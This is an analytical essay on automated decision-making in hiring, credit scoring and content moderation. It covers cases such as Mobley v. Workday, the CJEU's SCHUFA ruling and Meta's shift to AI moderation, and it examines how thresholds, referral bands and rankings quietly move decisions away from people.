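*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about shared software. If every firm uses the same ranking, the runner-up at one firm may come first at the next, because the winner has left the pool. The argument holds for tools that rank applicants against each other and pass a fixed number. But Pymetrics compares each score with a fixed cut-off, so the remaining applicants don't benefit when a stronger rival leaves.

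Applying more widely does help. Pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic simulation, which limited people to positions connected with their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. A recommendation only places an applicant among those a recruiter might consider.

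### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he submitted more than 100 applications to employers using Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs argue raises doubts about whether a person reviewed the applications. The speed does raise that doubt, but a simple question from the employer, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence, can produce a rejection just as quickly.

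An early dispute was whether discrimination law applies to software vendors at all. A federal court in California decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court also wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

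This reasoning comes close to the distinction between formal and real authority, because it takes into account who performs the function as well as who holds the right to decide. In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed applicants to bring age discrimination claims together. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), the court viewed the sorting and ranking of applicants as a unified policy and thought the rankings could amount to a hiring recommendation.

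Judge Rita Lin widened the case in June 2026 by letting claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). But Workday does not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

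In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In its filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.

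That is an argument from formal authority, and it may also be correct about real authority if recruiters at these employers read the applications that the tools rated poorly. Whether they do could vary by employer, which is partly why Workday says the court would have to examine the question job by job.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. This objection is serious, but applicants cannot easily answer it, because a rejection letter looks the same whether software or a person made the decision. The company adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. These reports do not show whether the two groups had equal rejection rates, because they leave out the applicants who got through. Equal rates would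 be good evidence that the features made little difference.

The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday is liable. It will hear both pending motions on 9 March 2027.

### The case for automated screening

Employers filtered applicants long before they had software for it, and often did it badly. Kaya and Bogers review experiments in which recruiters preferred identical CVs when the name was associated with men or with white applicants. On recruitment platforms, people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer messages from recruiters. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions in their experiment. Removing the software would therefore not make hiring fair. We cannot tell whether people or software discriminate more by comparing this 7% with the 10.6% for pymetrics, because the two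 figures come from different measures.

Automation can also improve the information recruiters get. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and made the hiring decisions.

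The AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them.

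This is strong evidence for automated interviewing in one kind of job but offers little evidence about filters, because the software gathered information and people did the selecting. Applicants had also passed an initial screen before random assignment, as ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) notes, so the experiment did not test that screen. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, likewise concludes that the results do not validate autonomous selection across occupations.

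*Better Together* (2025) tested an AI interview as a way of deciding which job applicants advance. In a field experiment with 36,862 applicants, the final-round pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for those who advanced through the AI interview than for those who advanced through résumé screening. Part of the gain may have come from the extra step discouraging applicants who were less keen on finding work. The evidence that suggests this is that people who completed the AI interview were more likely to report a new job later, even if they had failed it. The experiment could not separate this effect from the value of the information the interview produced.

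A manager can make better hires and still lose control over hiring. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a filter that closely matches the manager's goals has a high α, so the manager loses less by not seeing every applicant. But the manager still does not choose among the applicants the filter removed, and would not notice if it got worse at finding good applicants.

An employer can get some of the benefit without removing anyone. At Jobindex, recruiters first see a list of recommended candidates, but they can ignore it and can always search the whole database. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters working without the recommender produced lists that were fairer by gender than the recommender's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who went through the recommendations and then searched for more people. These findings are tentative because the recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations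 for, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

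## Scoring and credit

A credit agency scores an applicant by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that the applicant will behave as those people did. A bank learns something about risk from a score of 87%, but whether the applicant gets a loan depends on a cut-off that somebody at the bank has to set.

### How a cut-off turns a number into an outcome

Suppose a lender earns 1,500 euros when a borrower repays and loses 9,000 when a borrower doesn't. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the lender breaks even when 1,500*p* = 9,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.857, so it will want to lend to anyone with a score above about 86%. If the finance department then raises its estimate of the loss to 12,000 euros, the break-even point rises to 0.889. An applicant at 87% is now refused instead of approved, although nothing about the applicant has changed. An officer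 who sees only "decline" can't tell whether the applicant's score fell or the lender raised the cut-off because it revised its own costs.

A credit score informs a lending decision when staff review applicants' files and can reach different outcomes for two people with the same score. It determines the decision when the lender refuses everyone below a cut-off. A lender can do both by setting two cut-offs. Software approves applicants above the upper cut-off, declines those below the lower one, and refers the rest to an underwriter, who assesses the risk of individual loans.

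Suppose a lender with 10,000 applications automatically approves 60% and declines 25%, and refers the other 15% for human review. It then moves its approval and decline cut-offs closer together, so that only 5% of applications fall between them.

| | Referral band of 15% | Referral band of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Software declines | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Underwriters decide | 1,500 | 500 |
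| Total approvals, if underwriters approve half of their cases | 6,750 | 6,750 |

The change removes 1,000 human decisions. Underwriters keep full authority over every application that reaches them, and the only record of the change may be two new numbers in a settings file. A manager who watches the approval rate will see no difference.

The total number of approvals can stay the same even when many individual decisions change. Suppose that underwriters used to approve 70% of the 500 referred applicants with the highest scores, 50% of the 500 in the middle and 30% of the 500 with the lowest. After the change, software approves all of the top 500 and declines all of the bottom 500. Now 150 people get loans that an underwriter would have refused, and another 150 are refused loans that an underwriter would have granted. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the software or the underwriters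 judge these applicants better.

A score can also steer the officer where no cut-off applies. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives the example of a loan manager who is too cautious and in effect takes the square root of the odds. An 80% chance of repayment means odds of 4 to 1, which the manager treats as 2 to 1, or 67%. An algorithm that has learned to predict this can report 94% instead, or about 16 to 1, which the manager treats as 80%. This may well produce better loans, but the algorithm still estimates 80% and displays 94% because of the effect that number has on the manager.

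### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine which company makes the decision when one calculates a score and another uses it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores German consumers. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

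SCHUFA told OQ her score, which *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, gives as 85.96%. If this was a probability of repayment, the lender in the example above would have approved OQ at its first estimate of losses and refused her at its second. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

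The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

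If only the bank made a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA at all. The CJEU rejected that reading in three steps:

- "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the calculation of a score.
- SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
- The score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Under the CJEU's ruling, SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered whether the scoring was automated rather than whether the loan approval was, so having a bank employee sign the refusal did not change SCHUFA's obligations.

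The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. People are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that affects them. If SCHUFA were right that it had decided nothing, it would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank could not have provided it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

In the terms used earlier, SCHUFA pointed to the bank's formal authority, while the CJEU looked at real authority. The bank was free to lend to OQ, but banks hardly ever lent to people with scores that low.

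Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out an odd consequence. One bank might refuse everyone below a fixed score, while another considers the same score along with payslips and an interview. SCHUFA would then have made a decision about the first bank's applicant but not the second's, although it did the same calculation for both. The distinction makes some sense, since how much control an early step has depends on what happens later. But it is an awkward basis for legal duties, because an agency has to give people some of the required information before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites an American law that requires agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

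The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, dispute the premise that lenders rely heavily on credit scores. In their experience, agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to base a decision solely on the score. Such a clause is evidence of what lenders have promised, but the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what they did. A lender could answer that finding with records of how often it approved people with low scores. Boardman and Lölfing's warning against applying the judgment to every supplier of predictive software is more convincing, because the judgment covers only scores on which somebody relies heavily.

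### Changes in the law since 2023

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. German law has a provision on the *use* of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision could authorise their *creation*.

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form an ordinary person can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the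 company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. If SCHUFA's scoring counts as a decision, this ruling makes it much harder to give the sort of answer OQ received, though it does not require anyone at the bank to read the file.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the Austrian Chamber of Labour interpreted the changes as a move away from the general ban on automated decisions. The member states' governments resisted, and an April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the article structured as a prohibition with limited exemptions.

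The same compromise would loosen the exemption for contracts by clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised text from May, adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. For a lender, the clarification would weaken one legal objection to shrinking the referral band to nothing, which is that underwriters could make those decisions. Applicants can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome, but human review would then depend on their asking for it.

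None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. The United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR.

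### Review on average and review in each case

The SCHUFA case involved one score and one lender, but many pipelines have more stages. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine how Article 22 applies when several steps, some automated and some manual, together affect a person. They doubt that courts and regulators will find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent.

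Part of the difficulty is determining which step counts as the decision. For the plumber at the second bank, it could be the payment categories, the income filter, the score, the queue or the officer's click. Article 22 applies if a court picks the score, as the CJEU did, but may not apply if it picks the click, because then a person made the decision. Binns and Veale warn that focusing on the last step distracts from the earlier ones, which can rule out an outcome before any person gets involved.

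They also point out that human review can be adequate for applicants in general but missing for some of them. Imagine a bank with 10,000 applications, where officers carefully read 9,000 files and a rule declines the other 1,000 because the applicants have no credit history. The bank can truthfully report that people review 90% of its applications. But for someone who moved to the country last year, the process is fully automatic. Because the right in Article 22 belongs to individuals, the 90% figure doesn't help that person. The finding in the SCHUFA case addresses this problem better than an average would, because it concerned what happened to applicants with insufficient scores.

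It is also unclear whether the law should consider a process's possible effects or only its actual effects. Suppose an automatic fraud check cancels 50 of the 10,000 applications and passes the rest to officers. If only actual effects count, Article 22 protects those 50 people, and the bank cannot know who they are until it has run the check. If possible effects count, the article covers all 10,000 applicants, including the 9,950 whose files an officer reads.

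The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell while the SCHUFA case was pending, saw this gap in protection as central to the case. Hildebrandt also warned that new AI laws will miss systems that follow fixed rules if they cover only systems that learn from data. The second bank's income filter follows a fixed rule, so such a law would not cover it.

### Do loan officers improve on the score?

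The best experiment available suggests that software judges borrowers better than underwriters do, so removing cases from the referral band would not necessarily make lending worse. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a sample of 140,000 car loan applications randomly assigned either to human underwriters or to software that handled the whole assessment. The software's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. They also carried higher interest rates, so borrowers did not necessarily benefit.

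Human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters fell behind on riskier and more complex ones, while the software's performance stayed fairly stable. A referral band usually sends difficult cases to people, so a lender that uses one may be giving them the cases they handle worst. The gap was also wider at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, as a subordinate's can with an employer's in Aghion and Tirole's model.

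The experiment compared human underwriting with full automation, so it does not show what happens when an officer sees the software's proposal and changes a few of the results. The lender gave the underwriters guidelines on how to value risk factors such as credit score and income, so they did not rely on intuition alone. Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, raised questions about what caused the difference and whether it would hold elsewhere.

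*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination and AI, cites research that found most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or systematically favoured groups that were already better off. An officer can use an override to approve someone like the plumber, but also to refuse someone the model would have accepted. A bank that asks officers to pay more attention to uncertain cases gives them more opportunities to make such refusals.

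Officers do sometimes add something systematic. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined bank managers who adjusted the ratings that a scorecard gave to business borrowers. Their final ratings differed substantially from the scorecard's, partly because the scorecard didn't account enough for differences between industries. Relatively simple machine learning programs could reproduce the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. Much of the managers' contribution was therefore regular enough to build into a better scorecard, although some of it was idiosyncratic. The programs' accuracy in copying the managers does not show that the managers were right about who would repay.

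The managers' discretion shrank over the years, and the paper offers two possible reasons. The scorecards may have improved, leaving less to correct, or the banks may have come to rely more on automatic ratings. Only the second would be a sign of drift, but either could reduce the number of adjustments. A bank could try to distinguish them by asking managers to rate a sample of borrowers without seeing the scorecard's result, then comparing both sets of ratings with later defaults.

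The general argument for scoring is that it is consistent. A fixed model gives the same data the same score at any time and in any branch. A lender can test the model on past loans and correct an error for everybody at once, which it cannot do with the habits of 200 loan officers. Officers' discretion has also long raised concerns about racial and sex discrimination. If their overrides tend to favour people who are already better off, lending by score alone could be fairer as well as more consistent.

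Scores applied consistently can still be less accurate for some groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that widely used American credit scores predict default less reliably for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. The main cause was thin credit files, which contain little information, so a more advanced model trained on the same records would not solve the problem. Lenders never learn whether people they refuse a mortgage would have repaid it, so the study used those people's defaults on other debts, such as car loans, as a partial substitute. Among approved borrowers, such defaults were highly correlated with mortgage default.

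When a file is thin, a model has little information to separate reliable borrowers from unreliable ones, so some reliable people will fall below the cut-off. More information could help them, and a person can collect it, as the clerk at the first bank did by phoning the plumber. The car loan experiment gives no reason to assume that underwriters would use such information well, but it was not designed to test thin files and phone calls. A lender could test this by giving officers time to investigate a random sample of thin-file applicants, lending to some whom the score would reject, and tracking whether the loans are repaid.

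Lenders still differ widely in how much they automate, which Khoei calls a puzzle given the apparent advantages. One possible reason is that a model fitted to ordinary years can go wrong when conditions change suddenly, as in the Covid pandemic, whereas an underwriter could ask whether an applicant's employer was still open. An experiment run in normal times would not measure this benefit of human review, and a lender that had already narrowed its referral band would probably have fewer underwriters to provide it.

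## Ranking and content moderation

Prioritisation means ordering cases so that some receive human attention first and others late or never. Unlike a filter, which removes cases, a ranking leaves them all available for review. That difference shrinks when cases arrive faster than people can review them. At the second bank, an application near the bottom of the list lapsed after ten days, although no rule had rejected it. Social media companies face a shortage of human attention on a far larger scale, and they rank posts to choose which ones their moderators will check against the company's rules.

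### A queue of 100,000 posts

Suppose users and software flag 100,000 posts a day on a platform whose moderators can review 5,000, or 5%. If flags double to 200,000 and the number of moderators stays the same, they can review only 2.5%. A post that used to rank 4,000th in the review queue will now rank about 8,000th, assuming the new flags resemble the old ones, and nobody will review it. This happens even though the company has not changed its rules, its ranking formula or the moderators' right to remove posts.

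Ranking can also help moderators find many more dangerous posts. Suppose 2,000 of the original 100,000 posts are dangerous. Moderators who take posts in order of arrival will find about 100 dangerous ones in a day. If a ranking puts 1,600 of them among the top 5,000, the same moderators will find 16 times as many.

The ranking has put the other 400 too low for moderators, who work down from the top, to reach them. The platform could estimate how many dangerous posts it misses by reserving 500 reviews a day for posts drawn at random from the rest of the queue. If two of the 500 were dangerous, that would suggest roughly 380 among the 95,000 that nobody reviews. The estimate would be shaky with one day's sample but reasonable with a month of samples.

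### From post to appeal on Facebook

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to report on their moderation. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes roughly the following pipeline.

1. *Detection.* Rate limits catch accounts that post faster than a person could. Matching software finds copies of text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely it is that new material breaks a rule. Users report posts too.
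2. *Automatic action.* Software usually removes a match. The AI models can remove a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or leave it alone. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that software may remove a post when it is "near-certain" of a violation and otherwise ranks it for review.
3. *Ranking.* Software orders the remaining posts by severity, by virality (how fast they are spreading) and by the likelihood that they break a rule.
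4. *Human review.* A moderator decides, and records which rule the post broke. Meta uses these records to train its models.
5. *Appeal.* The user can ask for another review, and may then be able to go to the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta funds and that rules on selected cases.

Meta says its moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or harmless posts. Software now settles the reports it can analyse, so a report does not guarantee that a person will look at the post. Whether a person reviews a complaint can depend on how it is worded. In the first half of 2025, EU users sent Facebook about 654,000 formal notices alleging illegal content, and Meta says it processed all of them manually.

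The fourth step gives moderators some influence over posts they never see, because the models learn from their decisions. But the models are then trained largely on posts that earlier models selected. Meta partly corrects for this by auditing random samples of automated and human decisions.

### Policy choices in the settings

Several numbers in such a pipeline are in effect decisions about speech. For example, a platform might remove any post its software rates at least 95% likely to break a rule and leave the others up. By the software's estimate, 19 of every 20 posts rated exactly 95% break a rule, so whoever chose that threshold treated one wrongful removal as being as bad as 19 violations left online. An engineer can lower the threshold to 80% in a minute, which reduces the 19 violations to 4, though legislators might argue over the same change for months.

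The ranking formula involves similar judgements. Suppose a platform multiplies severity, likelihood and expected views. A threat against one woman in a local group, with a severity of 9, a likelihood of 0.9 and 200 expected views, gets 1,620 points. A dubious health tip, with a severity of 3, a likelihood of 0.5 and 50,000 expected views, gets 75,000 and ranks far above it. If the platform uses the base-10 logarithm of views instead, so that each tenfold increase in audience adds the same amount, the threat gets 18.6 points and the health tip 7.0. Both formulas use severity, reach and likelihood, the factors Meta names, but moderators would review different posts first.

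Staffing determines how far down the list reviewers get. Companies also choose whose posts get additional review, as Meta does through its cross-check programme. In its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta says its teams consulted the board about extending the programme to more people.

Senior managers have a great deal of say over these settings, though moderators may have little. Denmark's Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar that found Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 through changes to its policies and approach. A company that can do this still controls its moderation as a whole, even if hardly any of its employees control what happens to a particular post.

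### What the label "automated" covers

In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Congress that more than 95% of the hate speech the company took down was "done by an AI" and that 98 or 99% of the terrorist content was "identified by an AI", according to AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*. The two phrases mean different things, because software can identify a post that a person then decides to remove.

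Matching also makes it harder to label a removal as human or automated. When software removes a copy of an image that a moderator banned last year, it applies a human judgement, but nobody has considered whether the new post is, say, a news report about the image. Meta lists matching among its automated tools. But it describes its handling of legal notices as manual, although it settles duplicate notices by reapplying the original decision.

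The label also leaves out ranking. A removal by a moderator counts as human even when software selected the post from 100,000 others. These statistics cover only removals, so they omit flagged posts that stay up because nobody reached them.

Platforms must explain each restriction to the affected user in a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.80 billion statements from the previous 180 days, submitted by 367 platforms, and 43% of the decisions were listed as fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to the moderation of speech because, according to Maynard, Google Shopping accounts for a large majority of the statements, and almost all of those concern product listings.

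Facebook's own figures are more useful because they separate the reasons for removal. In the EU, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically. Spam made up nearly half of these removals, and 66% of the rest were automated.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
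| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

People still made most of the removals for bullying and incitement, where context matters a great deal. Software handled most nudity removals, and nudity had a much higher restoration rate. This does not prove that the software was less accurate than the moderators, because the rules differ in difficulty, the complaints cover removals by both software and people, and some restorations relate to complaints from earlier periods.

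Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Two years earlier the automated share was 80%, according to Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024). But the older figure covers videos, while TikTok's totals have included comments since the second half of 2025, so some of the rise may come from counting comments that software would have handled anyway.

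### Mistakes and reversals

Meta estimates its "precision", the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, by having people label samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one Facebook removal in eleven was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, a more flattering figure. Both can be true, because a platform that hosts 100,000 posts, removes 1,000 and gets 90 of those wrong has a precision of 91% and has wrongly removed 0.09% of its content. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle News.

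Precision doesn't measure the violations that Meta missed, so Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% to 0.20% between late 2025 and mid-2026, which Meta attributes to world events. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence too. This could make the estimates cheaper and more detailed. But if the model that measures prevalence misreads the same slang as the model that removes posts, the estimates would leave out violations that the removal model missed. To detect this, Meta would need to keep some samples that only people label.

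Another indicator is the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. For Facebook posts and comments in EU languages, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and German at 18.5%. Meta calls the measure approximate because some restored posts were not mistakes and some mistakes are never restored. Low rates may also mean that people rarely appeal. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The other 2.4% of about 105 million automated removals is about 2.5 million.

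Appeals restore a lot of material. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned platforms' decisions in more than three quarters of its rulings, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Users chose which cases to bring, and the centre decided some in their favour only because the platform had not sent it the content, so this share is not an error rate for ordinary moderation.

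An appeal also requires someone to notice the decision and object. People whose posts are removed have a reason to do so. People who report a threat can also complain if it is left up, and EU users made 1.9 million such complaints about Facebook posts and comments, which led to about 190,000 removals. But nobody can appeal about a dangerous post that nobody has reported. Slaughter and May note that the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's ways of reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not comply with the DSA.

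### The Oversight Board on automation

The Oversight Board's best-known case on image matching concerned a political cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man. Someone had added the cartoon to Meta's bank of banned images, so software removed it whenever a user posted it. According to The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case.

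In this case, reviewers overruled the software about 210 times without changing what it did next, because each reviewer could restore only one post and the mistake was in the bank. The board concluded that such banks "can amplify the impact of incorrect decisions by individual human reviewers". Meta now says that it monitors how often appeals succeed and rechecks entries with abnormal results. This would address the failure if the rechecks are prompt.

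The Oversight Board's 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes automated classifiers as deciding what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a person. By that account, software decides which content people review, as well as much of what happens to the rest. According to Mor's summary in *Meta’s Oversight Board’s Report on AI*, the paper also considers both wrongful removals and failures to remove content, discusses moderation during conflicts, and recommends giving researchers access to relevant data.

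In 2026 the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board responded to the company's plan for more advanced AI. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they worry about language models "effectively deciding" what speech remains online without human rights at their core, and ask for regular audits, published test results and independent oversight. The board may not be well placed to provide that oversight, because GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reports that its role at Meta has come into question as the company's priorities shift and its investment shrinks.

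### Replacing moderators with AI

In 2020, the Covid pandemic led platforms to send moderators home. Facebook said that August that its automated systems had become even more important now that its workforce was largely remote. Researchers value the episode as a natural experiment because the pandemic, rather than better software, caused the shift toward automation. It showed that a company can come to rely more on automation within weeks for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

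Much of the longer trend was gradual. When Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers, its product manager Ryan Barnes told reporters that all violations still received some substantial human review, according to VentureBeat. Barnes expected more automation for less severe posts that were not spreading quickly. By the first half of 2025, software was making four in five of Facebook's removals in the EU. Such a shift can happen through many small adjustments to thresholds.

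The fall in TikTok's EU moderation staff was less gradual than it first appears, since most of it happened during 2025. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than before, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* (Mobile Marketing Reads) gives 5,807 for that December. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Shopifreaks, 2026) gives 3,738 for the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year. Managers must have approved cuts on that scale, but the transparency reports show only the lower headcount. The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen (2025) confirmed that it allows automated moderation and has no specific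 rules on resources, but requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently and handle complaints effectively.

Meta, by contrast, announced in March 2026 that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its moderators (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology has consistently beaten existing systems in all of Meta's tests. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models, decide appeals over disabled accounts and make the most complex, high-impact decisions.

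In June, the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). AI already did half of all content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), though the 90% in that title refers to work on certain formats, not to staff. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes the change as rerouting requests for human review to language models. AI would then perform the fourth step of the pipeline above as well as the first three.

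Meta's leaders chose this course and published it, so it is delegation rather than drift. That is less certain for the complex cases they reserved for people. Someone or something has to recognise a case as complex before it can reach an expert. If software does the sorting, a model that is confidently wrong about a sarcastic post will not pass it on. Meta could change how much people decide by adjusting that sorting, without a new announcement.

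Accounts of the results conflict. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some "skeleton teams" had lost half or two thirds of their staff. They also said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that wronged users found it harder to reach anyone who could help. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's reply that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because the AI could do better than people on average but worse in some languages, and users could find it harder to get help even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. Results by language and type of violation would help settle the matter.

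### Volume and harm to moderators

The strongest practical argument for automation is that platforms as large as Meta's receive too many posts for a person to approve each one. Meta counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. If the figure were 200 billion and a moderator needed ten seconds to review each piece, Meta would need more than a million full-time moderators.

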